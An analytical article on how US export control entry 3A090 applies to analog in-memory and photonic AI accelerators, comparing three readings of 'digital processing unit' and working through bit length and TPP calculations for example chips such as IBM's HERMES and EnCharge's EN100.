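BIS expanded the controls on digital chips by adding lower thresholds and removing the data-transfer condition, but it may have loosened them for analog chips. Before 17 November 2023, an accelerator with enough analog arrays and fast enough links clearly needed a licence for China. Since then, its exporter has been able to argue that the arrays aren't digital processing units and that only the less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, applies.

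The new formula gives a definite operation count for the array in the example, and the weights no longer affect it. The array completes 65,536 MACs every 100 nanoseconds, or 0.655 MacTOPS, which is 1.31 TOPS, so a chip needs 458 arrays to reach 600 TOPS. But the exporter must now supply a bit length. If the arrays count as digital processing units, the 458 of them have a TPP of about 4,800 at 8 bits and about 2,400 at 4 bits.

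BIS gave no reason for leaving out analog units, either in its replies to the comments on 3A090 or in its account of the new text. It most likely dropped them as a side effect of simplifying the text, because paragraph a.3 depended on the definition of a primitive computational unit, which contained the confusing counting rule. But BIS could have removed the rule and kept the paragraph by adding one sentence that multiplied the new MAC-based operation rate by 8 for analog units.

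BIS may also have thought that "digital processing units" was broad enough, because nearly every analog accelerator contains some digital circuits. Or it may have decided that analog chips were too slow to matter. A deliberate exemption would be hard to reconcile with the statement that the revision expanded the control, although BIS may have been thinking only of the digital chips then on sale.

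BIS's preamble to the 2023 rule is an imperfect guide to what the agency intended. In one reply, BIS says the revised entry keeps the data-transfer condition, but the new text of 3A090 contains no such condition. If BIS could misdescribe a requirement that had applied to every chip in the entry, it could easily have overlooked how the revision affected analog chips.

The other public comments may contain a fuller explanation, as may the papers of the advisory committee that worked closely with BIS on the new notes. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained that nobody can infer the reason for a technical threshold from the entry alone, and asked BIS to share its justifications with its advisory committees. BIS replied that it tries to give them this background, particularly in closed sessions.

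A note to 3A090 has survived almost unchanged from the 2022 text. It lists kinds of chip that the entry includes, among them "neural processors" and "in-memory processors". In 2022 an in-memory processor could qualify whether it was digital or analog. The entry now covers chips with digital processing units. Some in-memory processors are wholly digital, so the note doesn't prove that BIS meant to keep controlling the analog ones.

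## What counts as a digital processing unit

Paragraphs a and b of 3A090, which contain the TPP thresholds, cover only integrated circuits with at least one digital processing unit. Any other device is outside both paragraphs, however fast it multiplies, so an exporter has to establish that a chip fits this description before calculating its TPP. A GPU does, but a chip that multiplies with current or light may not.

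The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't define "digital processing unit" in the entry. *The Commerce Control List* uses single quotation marks for terms defined in the entry itself, such as 'total processing performance', and double quotation marks for terms defined in the general glossary. The term "digital processing units" appears in the entry without quotation marks. Some defined terms also lack them, but the glossary doesn't include this one, and BIS wrote "N/A" in the entry's space for related definitions, which leaves the ordinary meaning of the words.

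The closest term in the glossary is "digital computer", which BIS defines as equipment that can accept, store, process and output data "in the form of one or more discrete variables", following stored instructions that the user can change. A discrete variable takes separate values, such as 0 and 1. By analogy, a digital processing unit would be a circuit that calculates with such values rather than with a continuously varying current or light beam.

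The glossary has a separate term, "hybrid computer", for equipment that processes data in both analog and digital form, so BIS considers how computers represent data during the calculation when it classifies them. An analog array usually has converters on both sides, so it receives and returns bits. An official who looked only at those inputs and outputs might count the array and its converters together as one digital processing unit. But "hybrid computer" better fits a machine built from such arrays, even if its users only see bits.

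### Three readings

The digital processors in the mixed chip discussed earlier perform 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives them a TPP of 1,600. The chip's analog arrays perform 450 trillion operations per second and would add 3,600 if they count and are treated as 8-bit. The text allows at least three views on whether they count.

On the narrow reading, only the digital processors do. The argument has three steps:

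1. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips "having one or more digital processing units having either of the following", and then gives the thresholds. The second "having" refers to the nearest noun, "units", so the thresholds apply to the digital units.
2. An analog array is not a digital unit.
3. The TPP formula adds up "all processing units", which must mean all the digital processing units that the entry has just mentioned.

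The chip's TPP is therefore 1,600. The first step is a problem because one of the thresholds is performance density, which depends on die area, a property of the whole chip rather than of an individual processing unit. If "having" refers to the chip, the third step must be justified on its own, and it requires adding the word "digital" to a formula that BIS wrote without it.

The broad reading takes the formula as written:

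1. A digital processing unit is a condition of entry, and one is enough.
2. Once a chip meets that condition, its TPP is the total for all processing units on the integrated circuit.
3. An array that multiplies and adds is a processing unit.

Under the broad reading, the chip's TPP is 5,200. One objection to this reading is that the formula needs a bit length for every unit it adds up, and BIS provides no way to find one for a voltage multiplied by a conductance. In 2022 BIS had a fixed factor of 8 for this, which it later deleted. If BIS wanted analog arrays in the total, it would probably have kept some way to score them. The broad reading also makes small components too important, because one slow digital processor can bring a very fast analog chip into the entry.

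The purposive reading starts from what the control is for:

1. BIS revised 3A090 in 2023 to cover more chips that, as the Bureau of Industry and Security put it, were "useful for training advanced AI with military applications".
2. An analog or photonic chip that can do this work creates the same risk as a digital one.
3. BIS had no reason to exempt a chip because of the kind of signal inside it, so the entry should cover anything that does the work of an AI chip.

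This reading also gives 5,200. It would still count the arrays if the chip had no digital processors, for a total of 3,600. But it makes the word "digital" meaningless, and exporters, who face penalties for shipping without a licence, need to be able to tell from the text when they need one. Many of the non-digital chips now on sale only run trained models, which also weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because BIS mentioned both the "development and deployment" of AI models among its concerns.

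CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that BIS probably didn't intend 3A090 to cover CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer. BIS had listed CPUs in a note to the less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, but not in the matching note to 3A090. Chip designers have since added matrix-multiplying circuits to CPUs, and some now exceed the thresholds. CSET thinks these CPUs need a licence because the text covers them, whatever BIS intended. By the same reasoning, hardware that the text doesn't cover should fall outside 3A090, even if BIS meant to include it.

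BIS doesn't always read its rules this way. In its 2023 answer about routers and switches, it relied on what it had intended. But that answer narrowed the control, and exporters have no reason to object to that. Using intent to extend a control beyond its wording is harder to justify.

### Evidence from the rest of the text

BIS's deletion of the 2022 analog paragraph is the best evidence against the purposive reading, because that paragraph covered analog chips with no digital units. The deletion is weaker evidence against the broad reading. In 2022 a separate paragraph added the analog and digital scores of a mixed chip together, and the phrase "all processing units" may now have the same effect in fewer words. That would fit BIS's description of the new text as simpler and wider.

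The note that lists neural and in-memory processors does little to show which of the three readings is right. It begins "Integrated circuits specified by 3A090 include", so it gives examples of chips that already meet the entry's conditions and can't extend the entry to chips that don't. The list also includes application-specific integrated circuits, a broad category in which most chips are nowhere near the thresholds. Since some in-memory processors are digital, every item on the list is consistent with all three readings.

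Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain a chip meeting the limits in 3A090. In a technical note to 4A090, BIS states that computers include digital, hybrid and analog computers. The note explains only the word "computers" and doesn't establish which chips meet 3A090, so it is weaker evidence that BIS still wants to control analog hardware than it first appears.

The mention of analog computers is still odd. On the narrow and broad readings, every chip in 3A090.a or 3A090.b has a digital processing unit. A computer that contains one will normally process some data digitally, which makes it a digital or hybrid computer. "Analog computers" therefore adds almost nothing to the note except on the purposive reading. The phrase is most likely left over from 2022, when BIS wrote the note and a wholly analog chip could meet 3A090. BIS probably didn't revisit the note when it deleted the analog paragraph.

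BIS has also said that only a general-purpose computer can fall under 4A090, and it gave DNA sequencing appliances as an example of equipment outside that category. A cabinet of photonic chips that only multiplies matrices for another machine might therefore be outside 4A090, whatever the status of its chips.

The evidence favours the broad reading. It is the only one that doesn't require adding or ignoring words in the text, and the missing bit length is a gap in the calculation method that a later rule or an official's decision could fill. The narrow reading is a plausible second choice, but an exporter who relied on it to ship a fast mixed chip to China without asking BIS would be taking a serious risk, because an official undecided between the two would probably consider the purpose of the control and choose the broad one.

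### What counts as one integrated circuit

The glossary defines several types of integrated circuit, but not "integrated circuit" itself. A monolithic integrated circuit has its circuit elements formed in or on a single piece of semiconductor. A multichip integrated circuit consists of two or more monolithic ones bonded to a common base. A hybrid integrated circuit combines chips, or chips and other components, into a unit that can be replaced as a whole but can't normally be taken apart. An optical integrated circuit is a monolithic or hybrid one with parts that detect light, emit it or perform another optical function.

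Being optical does not exclude a chip from 3A090. BIS refers readers of 3A090 to a note in 3A001 for examples of integrated circuits, and that note includes optical ones. BIS already named optical and neural network integrated circuits in 3A001 in its April 2008 list, alongside flash memories and analog-to-digital converters.

Several dies in one package generally count as one integrated circuit. BIS refers to the "final packaged IC" when it tells foundries how to count transistors, and to "co-packaged integrated circuits" when it discusses memory and logic sold together. Separate packages on a circuit board are each their own integrated circuit, and the board fits the definition of an "electronic assembly", which can normally be disassembled. BIS confirmed in 2023 that 3A090 depends on the performance of a single chip.

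### The readings applied to three devices

Suppose the chip with 450-TOPS analog arrays and digital circuits around them is a single 600 mm² die with non-planar transistors, and its maker sells it for data centres. It is plainly an integrated circuit. On the narrow reading, its TPP is 1,600 and its performance density is 2.7, which is too low for 3A090. On the broad reading, its TPP is 5,200 and it falls under 3A090.a. If an official treated the arrays as 4-bit, its TPP would be 3,400 and its performance density 5.7, which would put it in 3A090.b.

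A simpler chip might have no digital processors, only converters, a controller and some adders that combine partial results. It contains digital circuits, but they may not be processing units. If a processing unit has to be able to multiply and accumulate, this chip has no digital one and is outside 3A090 even on the broad reading. If any digital circuit that transforms data counts, the adders are enough to bring the chip under 3A090 on that reading. The formula doesn't settle which definition applies, because a processing unit that performs no multiplications could contribute zero.

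When a photonic die is packaged with a digital die, the package's TPP depends on which reading applies. In this example, the photonic die performs 350 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 5,600, and a small processor on the digital die adds 80. On the narrow reading, only the digital die counts, so the package has a TPP of 80 and is far outside the entry. On the broad reading, both dies count, and the total of 5,680 puts the package in 3A090.a. Treating the light as 8-bit would lower that total to 2,880, but the package would stay in 3A090.a because the digital die has only 50 mm² of non-planar silicon, which gives a density of 58.

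Suppose the manufacturer puts the two dies in separate packages on one card. If the photonic package contains no digital processing unit, it is outside 3A090 even on the broad reading, and only the purposive reading still covers it. The digital package is much too slow to be covered. The card does the same calculations as before, perhaps with some loss of speed and energy efficiency between the packages. This is a weakness in the broad reading, because a designer can escape the control by moving a minor component a few centimetres.

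A passive optical element, such as a glass plate with a fixed surface pattern, can diffract light so that the brightness pattern leaving it is the result of a matrix multiplication. The plate uses no power and has no electronics. If it connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs and the light changes a billion times per second, it performs the equivalent of 1,000 trillion MACs per second. At 8 bits, that would be a TPP of 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

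But the plate has no digital processing unit and isn't an integrated circuit. BIS's definitions refer to semiconducting material and to parts of an electronic circuit, and a piece of patterned glass has neither. A passive network of light channels etched into silicon comes closer, although those channels aren't parts of an electronic circuit in any ordinary sense. A passive element also has no peak speed of its own, because its speed depends on the light sources and detectors the buyer adds. Even the purposive reading would cover a passive element only if the words "integrated circuits" were disregarded as well as "digital". The exporter would still need to check 4A004, the older entry that names optical computers.

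| Device | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog arrays and digital processors on one die | outside | 3A090.a (3A090.b if the arrays are 4-bit) | same as broad |
| Photonic and digital dies in one package | outside | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| The same dies in separate packages | outside | outside | photonic package in 3A090.a |
| Passive glass plate | outside | outside | outside, unless BIS also disregards "integrated circuits" |

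Digital spiking chips such as Loihi 2 calculate with discrete values throughout, so they have digital processing units on any reading. The difficulty is counting what those units do.

### How an exporter gets an answer

Most exporters classify their own products. The law doesn't generally require them to ask BIS first, but they bear the consequences of a mistake. Self-classification is usually safe for a small analog chip in a camera or a laptop, because the chip would be below the thresholds even if every unit counted. It is much less safe for a data-centre chip that is outside 3A090 only if "digital processing unit" is read narrowly.

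That exporter can file a classification request. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, one request can cover up to six items and normally goes through the agency's online system, with brochures, specifications or technical papers attached. BIS replies with the ECCN, down to the sub-paragraph where appropriate, or with EAR99, and assigns the decision a CCATS tracking number. For a mixed chip, it would help to state the performance of the digital units and the analog arrays separately, say which dies share a package, and note that the classification depends on the phrase "all processing units".

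An advisory opinion suits a more general question. The exporter writes to BIS by post, by email or through its website to ask how it interprets a provision. A company that is still designing its chip and can't yet give precise specifications could ask whether analog arrays count towards TPP at all. It could also describe a particular buyer and destination and ask whether it would need a licence and would be likely to get one. The opinion doesn't commit BIS to granting the licence later, but it can influence an industry for a long time, as the 2009 opinion on cloud computing did.

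Outsiders learn little from individual cases. BIS keeps information about licence applications confidential unless a senior Commerce Department official approves its release. Manufacturers often publish ECCNs for their products, but a published code may be only the company's own classification.

CSET compared more than 900 AI chip products with the thresholds, using data sheets and news articles. Its list of CPUs includes three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip, which may need a full licence for China, and 13 Intel Xeon processors that appear to qualify for the notification exception. CSET warns that the list is not a compliance tool. Even for these digital chips, it had to settle questions that BIS hasn't addressed, such as whether to use a processor's base clock speed or its faster boost speed.

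A published classification code for one of today's analog or photonic chips would probably not show which reading BIS prefers. Lightmatter's photonic processor, for example, has a TPP of about 1,048 with every optical operation counted at 16 bits, so it is outside 3A090 on all three readings. A classification would be informative only for a data-centre chip that is below the thresholds when its digital units are counted alone, but above them when its analog or optical units are included.

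## Bit length in analog in-memory computing chips

If an analog array counts towards a chip's TPP, as it does on the broad reading, the exporter needs the array's peak rate of multiply-accumulates and the bit length of the operation. The exporter can calculate the rate from the array's dimensions and speed, but since BIS dropped the fixed factor of 8, the rule has had no method for finding the bit length of a voltage or a conductance.

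### The path through an array

IBM's 64-core HERMES chip is a useful example because its designers documented every stage. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, describe an array of 256 × 256 cells in each core. The cells use phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. A calculation runs as follows:

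1. An 8-bit input arrives, and a circuit turns it into a voltage pulse. The length of the pulse represents the number.
2. The pulse reaches a cell whose conductance represents the weight. The charge that flows through the cell is proportional to the input times the weight.
3. The currents from 256 cells add up on a shared wire.
4. A converter at the end of the wire turns the total into two 12-bit numbers, one for positive and one for negative current.
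5. Digital circuits change these to 16-bit floating-point numbers, correct known errors, and round the result to 8 bits for the next layer.

The chip handles 8-bit, 12-bit and 16-bit numbers around a single multiplication, while the weight is a conductance with no stated bit length.

Other designs vary the height of the voltage instead of its duration, or add up charge on capacitors instead of current. EnCharge AI, the maker of the EN100, uses capacitors. Its chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan (2025), argues in *The 1000X Play for 2035?* that metal capacitors are intrinsically precise, whereas noise and manufacturing variations disturb currents. He claims the same accuracy as 8-bit digital hardware, so the company would find it awkward to tell an export official that its arrays work at fewer bits.

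### Five possible bit lengths

Suppose a chip's arrays complete 300 trillion MACs per second. The software supplies 16-bit inputs, which a converter reduces to 6 bits. The cells hold nominal 8-bit weights, the output converters produce 10-bit results, and noise leaves those results accurate to about 4 bits. Each of these numbers gives a different TPP:

| Where the bit length comes from | Bits | TPP |
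|---|---|---|
| Software's number format | 16 | 9,600 |
| Input converter | 6 | 3,600 |
| Stored weight | 8 | 4,800 |
| Output converter | 10 | 6,000 |
| Accuracy of the result | 4 | 2,400 |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's largest-input rule, the bit length is that of the converted signal or the stored weight, whichever is larger. Here that is 8 bits, so the TPP is 4,800 and the chip falls under 3A090.a.

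The array never multiplies 16-bit numbers, even though many networks keep their numbers in that format. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) explains that the input converter first rounds them to a smaller set of levels. This weakens the case an official could make for a bit length of 16 based on the network's number format.

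The output converter's resolution describes the result, which the current definition leaves out. It may be the most important of the five numbers to a circuit designer. According to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025), a converter's energy use quadruples with each extra bit once noise limits its accuracy, so designers try to remove even one bit.

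The nominal 8 bits fits the text of the definition better than 4 bits does, because the definition refers to the length of the inputs, not their accuracy. A 16-bit number in a digital chip is still 16 bits long when only its first four bits are reliable. The exporter's best argument for 4 bits is that if noise hides everything beyond the fourth bit, the chip does no more useful work than a 4-bit digital chip of the same speed, so BIS should treat the two alike.

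Even if the exporter wins the argument for 4 bits, 3A090 still covers a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 if its performance density is at least 1.6, which includes any chip with up to 1,500 mm² of non-planar logic. If that area is 405 mm² or less, the density is at least 5.92 and the chip stays in 3A090.a. Between 405 and 1,500 mm², it falls under 3A090.b. The chip falls outside both paragraphs only if its package has more than 1,500 mm² of non-planar logic or is wholly planar, which leaves its density undefined. The bit length matters much more for a workstation chip, because the entry covers it at a TPP of 4,800 but not at 2,400.

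### Why effective bits are hard to pin down

Engineers describe the accuracy of an analog result in effective bits. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, divide the size of the correct answer by the size of the error and take the base-2 logarithm. One of their circuits had an average relative error of 0.186, which is equivalent to 2.4 effective bits.

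A different convention compares the error with the rounding error of an ideal converter, and it gives a lower figure. *A 28nm 1.80Mb/mm2 Digital/Analog Hybrid SRAM-CIM Macro Using 2D-Weighted Capacitor Array* (2025) reports a measured error of 0.435% for a single array. By the formula of Zuo and colleagues that is 7.8 bits. If the percentage refers to the array's full output range, the converter convention gives about 6. At 300 trillion MACs per second, the TPP would be about 4,700 by one method and 3,600 by the other. (This array also computes part of each result digitally and part in analog, and then adds the two. An official who counted only digital units would have to split a single multiply-accumulate.)

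The number of effective bits in an output also depends on the size of the array. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits on it: the precision of the stored conductances, the resolution of the input converter, and the number of rows active at once. Syed, Coccia and colleagues at IBM measured more than 5 effective bits with a new type of phase-change cell, compared with the 3 to 4 bits they consider typical of current systems (*Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, 2026). Their array had only 10 × 8 cells, so the same cells might give fewer effective bits in a 256 × 256 array.

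Accuracy also changes with time, because the conductance of a phase-change cell drifts after programming. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) simulates an image classifier on such cells one day after programming, with and without a method for making the network tolerate the errors:

| Output converter | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with the method |
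|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| 6 bits | 44.1% | 82.2% |
| 8 bits | 44.4% | 82.5% |

Going from 6 to 8 bits gains almost nothing without the method, and a 4-bit converter with it gives much better results than an 8-bit converter without it. How useful the hardware is therefore depends heavily on software that the buyer can install later. To use effective bits, an official would have to specify a formula, an array size, an age and a set of test data, and BIS has specified none of these.

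Using effective bits as the bit length doesn't always favour the exporter. *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* describes a way to program weights to 10.5 effective bits on a 28-nanometre array. If BIS used that figure as the bit length of the stored weights, the chip in the example would have a TPP of 6,300.

Chips from the US company TetraMem show how far a memory cell's capability can differ from a product's number format. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) reports 11 bits per memory device for an earlier TetraMem chip. According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), the company's new 12-nanometre MLX300, whose design has been sent for manufacture, stores 4-bit weights. An exporter would naturally call those weights 4-bit. If the same cells could hold 11 bits, an official might ask whether the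 chip's design limits them to 4 or only the software does.

### Splitting weights and inputs

Designers can get more precision from imprecise cells by splitting a weight across several of them, like the digits of a number. Two cells with 16 levels each can hold an 8-bit weight if one counts 16 times as much as the other. If both count equally, their sum has only 31 possible values, just under 5 bits, but their random errors partly cancel.

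In *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*, Aktukmak and Roberts (2026) calculate the best ratio between the cells from their measured noise. In a simulation, their split was 3.3 decibels more accurate than the 16-to-1 split, a gain of about half an effective bit. Depending on the ratio, the same two cells can have a nominal bit length from 5 to 8, and the longest isn't necessarily the most accurate. HERMES gives equal significance to the paired devices that store each weight.

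Bit slicing takes the splitting further by giving each bit, or small group of bits, its own column of cells. In the small layer from the introduction, the first output has the weights 4, 5 and 1, or 100, 101 and 001 in binary. The chip stores the first digits (1, 1, 0) in one column, the middle digits (0, 0, 0) in another and the last digits (0, 1, 1) in a third. With the inputs 2, 0 and 3, the columns produce the sums 2, 0 and 3. Digital circuits multiply these sums by 4, 2 and 1 and add the results to get 8 + 0 + 3 = 11.

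Bit-serial input likewise splits the signals, but sends the parts one after another instead of using extra cells. The inputs 2, 0 and 3 are 10, 00 and 11 in binary. The chip first sends the left-hand digits (1, 0, 1), which gives 4 + 1 = 5, and then the right-hand digits (0, 0, 1), which gives 1. Doubling the first result and adding the second again gives 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

Both methods exchange speed for precision. Suppose an array can complete R trillion MACs per second on one-bit inputs and one-bit weights. Multiplying a-bit inputs by w-bit weights takes a × w times as many of these small steps, so the rate falls to R ÷ (a × w). The TPP is twice that rate times the larger of a and w, which simplifies to 2R divided by the smaller of the two. For a chip with R = 9,600:

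| Input bits × weight bits | Trillion MACs per second | TPP | 2 × rate × both bit lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 150 | 2,400 | 19,200 |
| 8 × 4 | 300 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| 4 × 4 | 600 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| 1 × 1 | 9,600 | 19,200 | 19,200 |

The highest TPP across bit lengths counts, so this chip reaches 4,800 if it offers a 4-bit mode, or 19,200 if the one-bit steps count as a mode. BIS compares only bit lengths for which the chip is "designed for MAC computation". The maker could reasonably argue that the one-bit steps do not qualify because their results are intermediate values that no user sees. But some neural networks use one-bit numbers, and the maker would lose that argument if the chip let customers run them.

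The trade-off is steeper in arrays that encode inputs as pulse lengths. A 4-bit input needs up to 15 time steps and an 8-bit input up to 255, so halving the bit length from 8 bits to 4 can make the array 17 times as fast and its TPP more than eight times as high. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports a similar drop in a simulated 65-nanometre array, whose normalised speed per square millimetre falls from 27 TOPS with 1-bit inputs and 2-bit weights to 0.1 TOPS with 7-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. The rule would calculate this array's TPP from its least precise mode.

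### One bit length or the product of two

The last column of the table is constant, which explains a habit in research papers on such circuits. To compare chips that work at different precisions, many engineers multiply the speed or energy efficiency by both the input bits and the weight bits. The 65-nanometre paper also multiplies by the output bits and adjusts for the manufacturing process. BIS multiplies by only one bit length, and the two conventions can put the same pair of chips in opposite orders:

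| | Speed | Input × weight | TPP | Speed × both bit lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 600 TOPS | 8 × 2 bits | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Chip B | 500 TOPS | 6 × 6 bits | 3,000 | 18,000 |

Chip A has a much higher TPP than chip B, but chip B does almost twice as much work when measured by the product of input and weight bits. Cutting chip A's weights to 2 bits brings no benefit under the rule, because the 8-bit inputs set the bit length.

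Neither convention is clearly right. The product reflects the number of one-bit multiplications inside a circuit, but a network that needs only 2-bit weights gains little from a chip that can multiply by 6-bit ones. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) does not convert results to one-bit equivalents, on the grounds that this would distort the comparison. An exporter who takes a speed from a research paper should check whether it already includes a factor for bit length, because the TPP formula would then count the bits twice.

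### Estimates for real chips

HERMES, a 144 mm² chip made on a 14-nanometre process, has a whole-chip peak of 63.1 TOPS with 8-bit inputs, so its arrays have a TPP of about 505. The designers ran all their accuracy tests in a slower mode that does each multiplication in four phases, and in that mode the chip classified 92.81% of a standard set of small images correctly. Springer Nature Communities' *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* puts the slower mode at 16.1 TOPS, which gives a TPP of 129, and its precision at 3 to 4 effective bits. The rule uses the peak, so the TPP of about 505 applies, although the designers reported no accuracy for the faster mode.

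HERMES has a TPP far below 1,600, but the choice of bit length would decide whether any larger single-die chip of the same design could need a licence. At 8 bits, HERMES has a TPP of 3.5 per square millimetre, so a 460 mm² data-centre chip with the same design and 14-nanometre non-planar transistors would exceed 1,600 and fall under 3A090.b. At 4 effective bits, even an 850 mm² chip, about the largest that standard equipment can print as one die, would have a TPP of only about 1,490 and fall outside the entry.

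On its *EN100* page, EnCharge AI advertises at least 200 TOPS for a 16-nanometre chip. That gives a TPP of 1,600 at 8 bits, exactly the lowest threshold in 3A090, and 800 at 4 bits. The company supports both bit lengths, and Peddie's *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (2026) notes that its sources don't specify which applies to the 200 TOPS figure. A card with four of the chips reaches about 1,000 TOPS, or 250 per chip, which would give each chip a TPP of 2,000 at 8 bits. The TOPS figures are all the company's own peak values, and it has published no benchmarks.

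For now, the EN100's market matters more than its bit length. EnCharge sells it for laptops and workstations, so the data-centre note should exempt it. But the company also promotes the four-chip card for "on-prem servers" and promises "data center AI performance", and BIS might regard some of those servers as a data centre. Without the exemption, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 would fall under 3A090.a if its die area were 270 mm² or less. EnCharge hasn't published the EN100's die area, but a much larger die would be hard to fit on its 22-millimetre-wide laptop card.

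The estimates below include one for the multiplication circuit that Zuo and colleagues tested. That estimate assumes a 4 × 4 array, 3-bit weights and a new result every 60 nanoseconds, the response time they measured.

| Hardware | Process | TPP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES, fastest mode | 14 nm | 505 | peak, whole chip |
| HERMES, accurate mode | 14 nm | 129 | peak in that mode, whole chip |
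| EN100 at 8 bits | 16 nm | 1,600–2,000 | maker's peak, whole chip |
| EN100 at 4 bits | 16 nm | 800–1,000 | same speed at 4 bits, whole chip |
| Zuo and colleagues' circuit | 40 nm | 0.0016 | measured response, one small array |

Many papers report only energy efficiency, in TOPS per watt, which isn't enough to calculate a TPP. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) warns that some of these figures cover only the memory array and leave out the high-power converters. Gopalakrishnan, for example, gives 150 TOPS per watt for EnCharge's 8-bit multiplications. An official who multiplied that by the EN100 card's 8.25 watts would get about 1,240 TOPS and a TPP of 9,900. The card's advertised speed is about a sixth of that, because most of the power goes to memory, control and moving data.

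### High precision from repeated low-precision steps

A chip can also reach high precision by correcting a rough answer several times. Zuo and colleagues, at Peking University, did this with memory cells that hold only 3 bits. Their system solves equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown list:

1. An analog circuit containing the most significant slice of A produces a rough value of x.
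2. Bit-sliced arrays containing all of A multiply it by that value, which shows how far the result is from b.
3. The first circuit solves for the remaining error, and the system adds the correction to x.
4. The cycle repeats until the error is small enough.

Each cycle added about 3 bits of precision. A 4 × 4 problem reached 24 bits, comparable to 32-bit floating point, after nine cycles.

The rule could use 3 bits for the cells or 24 for the numbers in the problem, depending on what counts as one multiplication. The most literal answer is 3, because each array multiplies by a 3-bit slice. If the whole bit-sliced calculation counts as one multiplication, its inputs are longer but its rate is much lower. In a 12-bit example from the paper, three cycles took 288 array operations, or 96 for each full multiplication of the matrix. Going from 3 bits to 12 therefore makes the bit length four times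 as large and the rate 96 times lower, so the TPP falls by a factor of 24. If the two counted as separate modes, the 3-bit figure would apply, because the rule takes the higher TPP.

Combining the speed of the individual steps with the precision of the final answer is a mistake, because using 24 bits with the 3-bit rate would make the TPP eight times too high. It would be even less justified for the solvers in *Noise-Adaptive Analog-Digital Preconditioning* (2026), where an analog array only supplies rough approximations that help a digital algorithm find the answer faster.

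In the circuit that produces the rough value of x, feedback amplifiers push the voltages towards a balance, and the settled voltages are the solution. Its MACs are hard to count because it doesn't work through a list of multiplications. A circuit for 32 unknowns has 32² = 1,024 cells, each multiplying a voltage by a conductance, while a digital processor would need operations in proportion to 32³, or about 33,000. Zuo and colleagues count the equivalent digital operations when they compare their method's projected speed with that of GPUs. For TPP, counting one MAC per cell is easier to defend, since the larger figure describes an algorithm that the circuit doesn't run. An exporter could also argue that the circuit performs no MACs in the sense of the formula, and the notes to 3A090 don't rule that out.

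In November 2026 the Chinese company Anatrix presented a chip based on this research, the AX100. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that the chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds and that factories can make it with mature processes. The report gives no matrix size, operation rate or bit length, so the chip's TPP can't be calculated from it.

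## Operations and bit length in photonic matrix multipliers

A photonic chip raises the same question about bit length as an analog memory array, but its MAC rate can also be hard to establish. A core that multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix performs one MAC per weight each time the inputs change. If several colours of light pass through the core at once, each carrying its own list of inputs, the rate grows in proportion:

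MACs per second = inputs × outputs × updates per second × number of wavelengths

Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Dispersion-Aware Modeling Framework for Parallel Optical Computing*, name the same factors and argue that matrix size and update rate are approaching physical limits, so the number of wavelengths is the easiest to increase. Teams often calculate their published speeds from some values they have tested and others they only expect to reach.

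### How the main designs multiply

An interferometer mesh is a grid of small devices that each take in two beams, mix them, delay one slightly and mix them again. The delay sets how much light leaves through each exit, so each device multiplies its two inputs by an adjustable 2 × 2 matrix. A mesh needs n(n − 1)/2 devices to form an n × n matrix, or 10 for a 5 × 5 matrix and 8,128 for a 128 × 128 one. A single mesh can only form matrices that keep the total light constant, so designers use two meshes with attenuators between them to form other matrices. The pair still counts as one matrix, because the second mesh helps form the weights and adds no multiplications for the user.

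*LightIN* describes a 4 × 4 chip of this general type with a speed of 1.92 TOPS. Multiplying a vector by a 4 × 4 matrix takes 16 MACs, or 32 operations, so 1.92 TOPS on one wavelength implies 60 billion updates per second (or 30 billion if light crosses the chip in both directions at once). Light also has a phase, which lets a mesh multiply complex numbers. One complex multiplication takes four ordinary ones, and BIS doesn't explain how to count it.

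In a modulator array, each weight is a separate component that lets through a set fraction of the light. Some designs use absorbing modulators, others tiny rings that each act on a chosen wavelength. A detector at the end of each row adds up what arrives. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built an array with nine inputs and three outputs. Its electronics supply four billion samples per second but use four samples for each number, so the inputs change a billion times per second:

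9 × 3 × 1 billion × 1 = 27 billion MACs per second

The last factor is 1 even though the chip uses several wavelengths, because they carry different entries of the same list. An exporter who multiplied by the number of wavelengths would count the same work several times. In the 32 × 32 version that Meyer and colleagues propose, four wavelengths would carry four separate lists, so the factor would be 4. That version would reach 8.2 TOPS, which gives a TPP of 66 at 8 bits.

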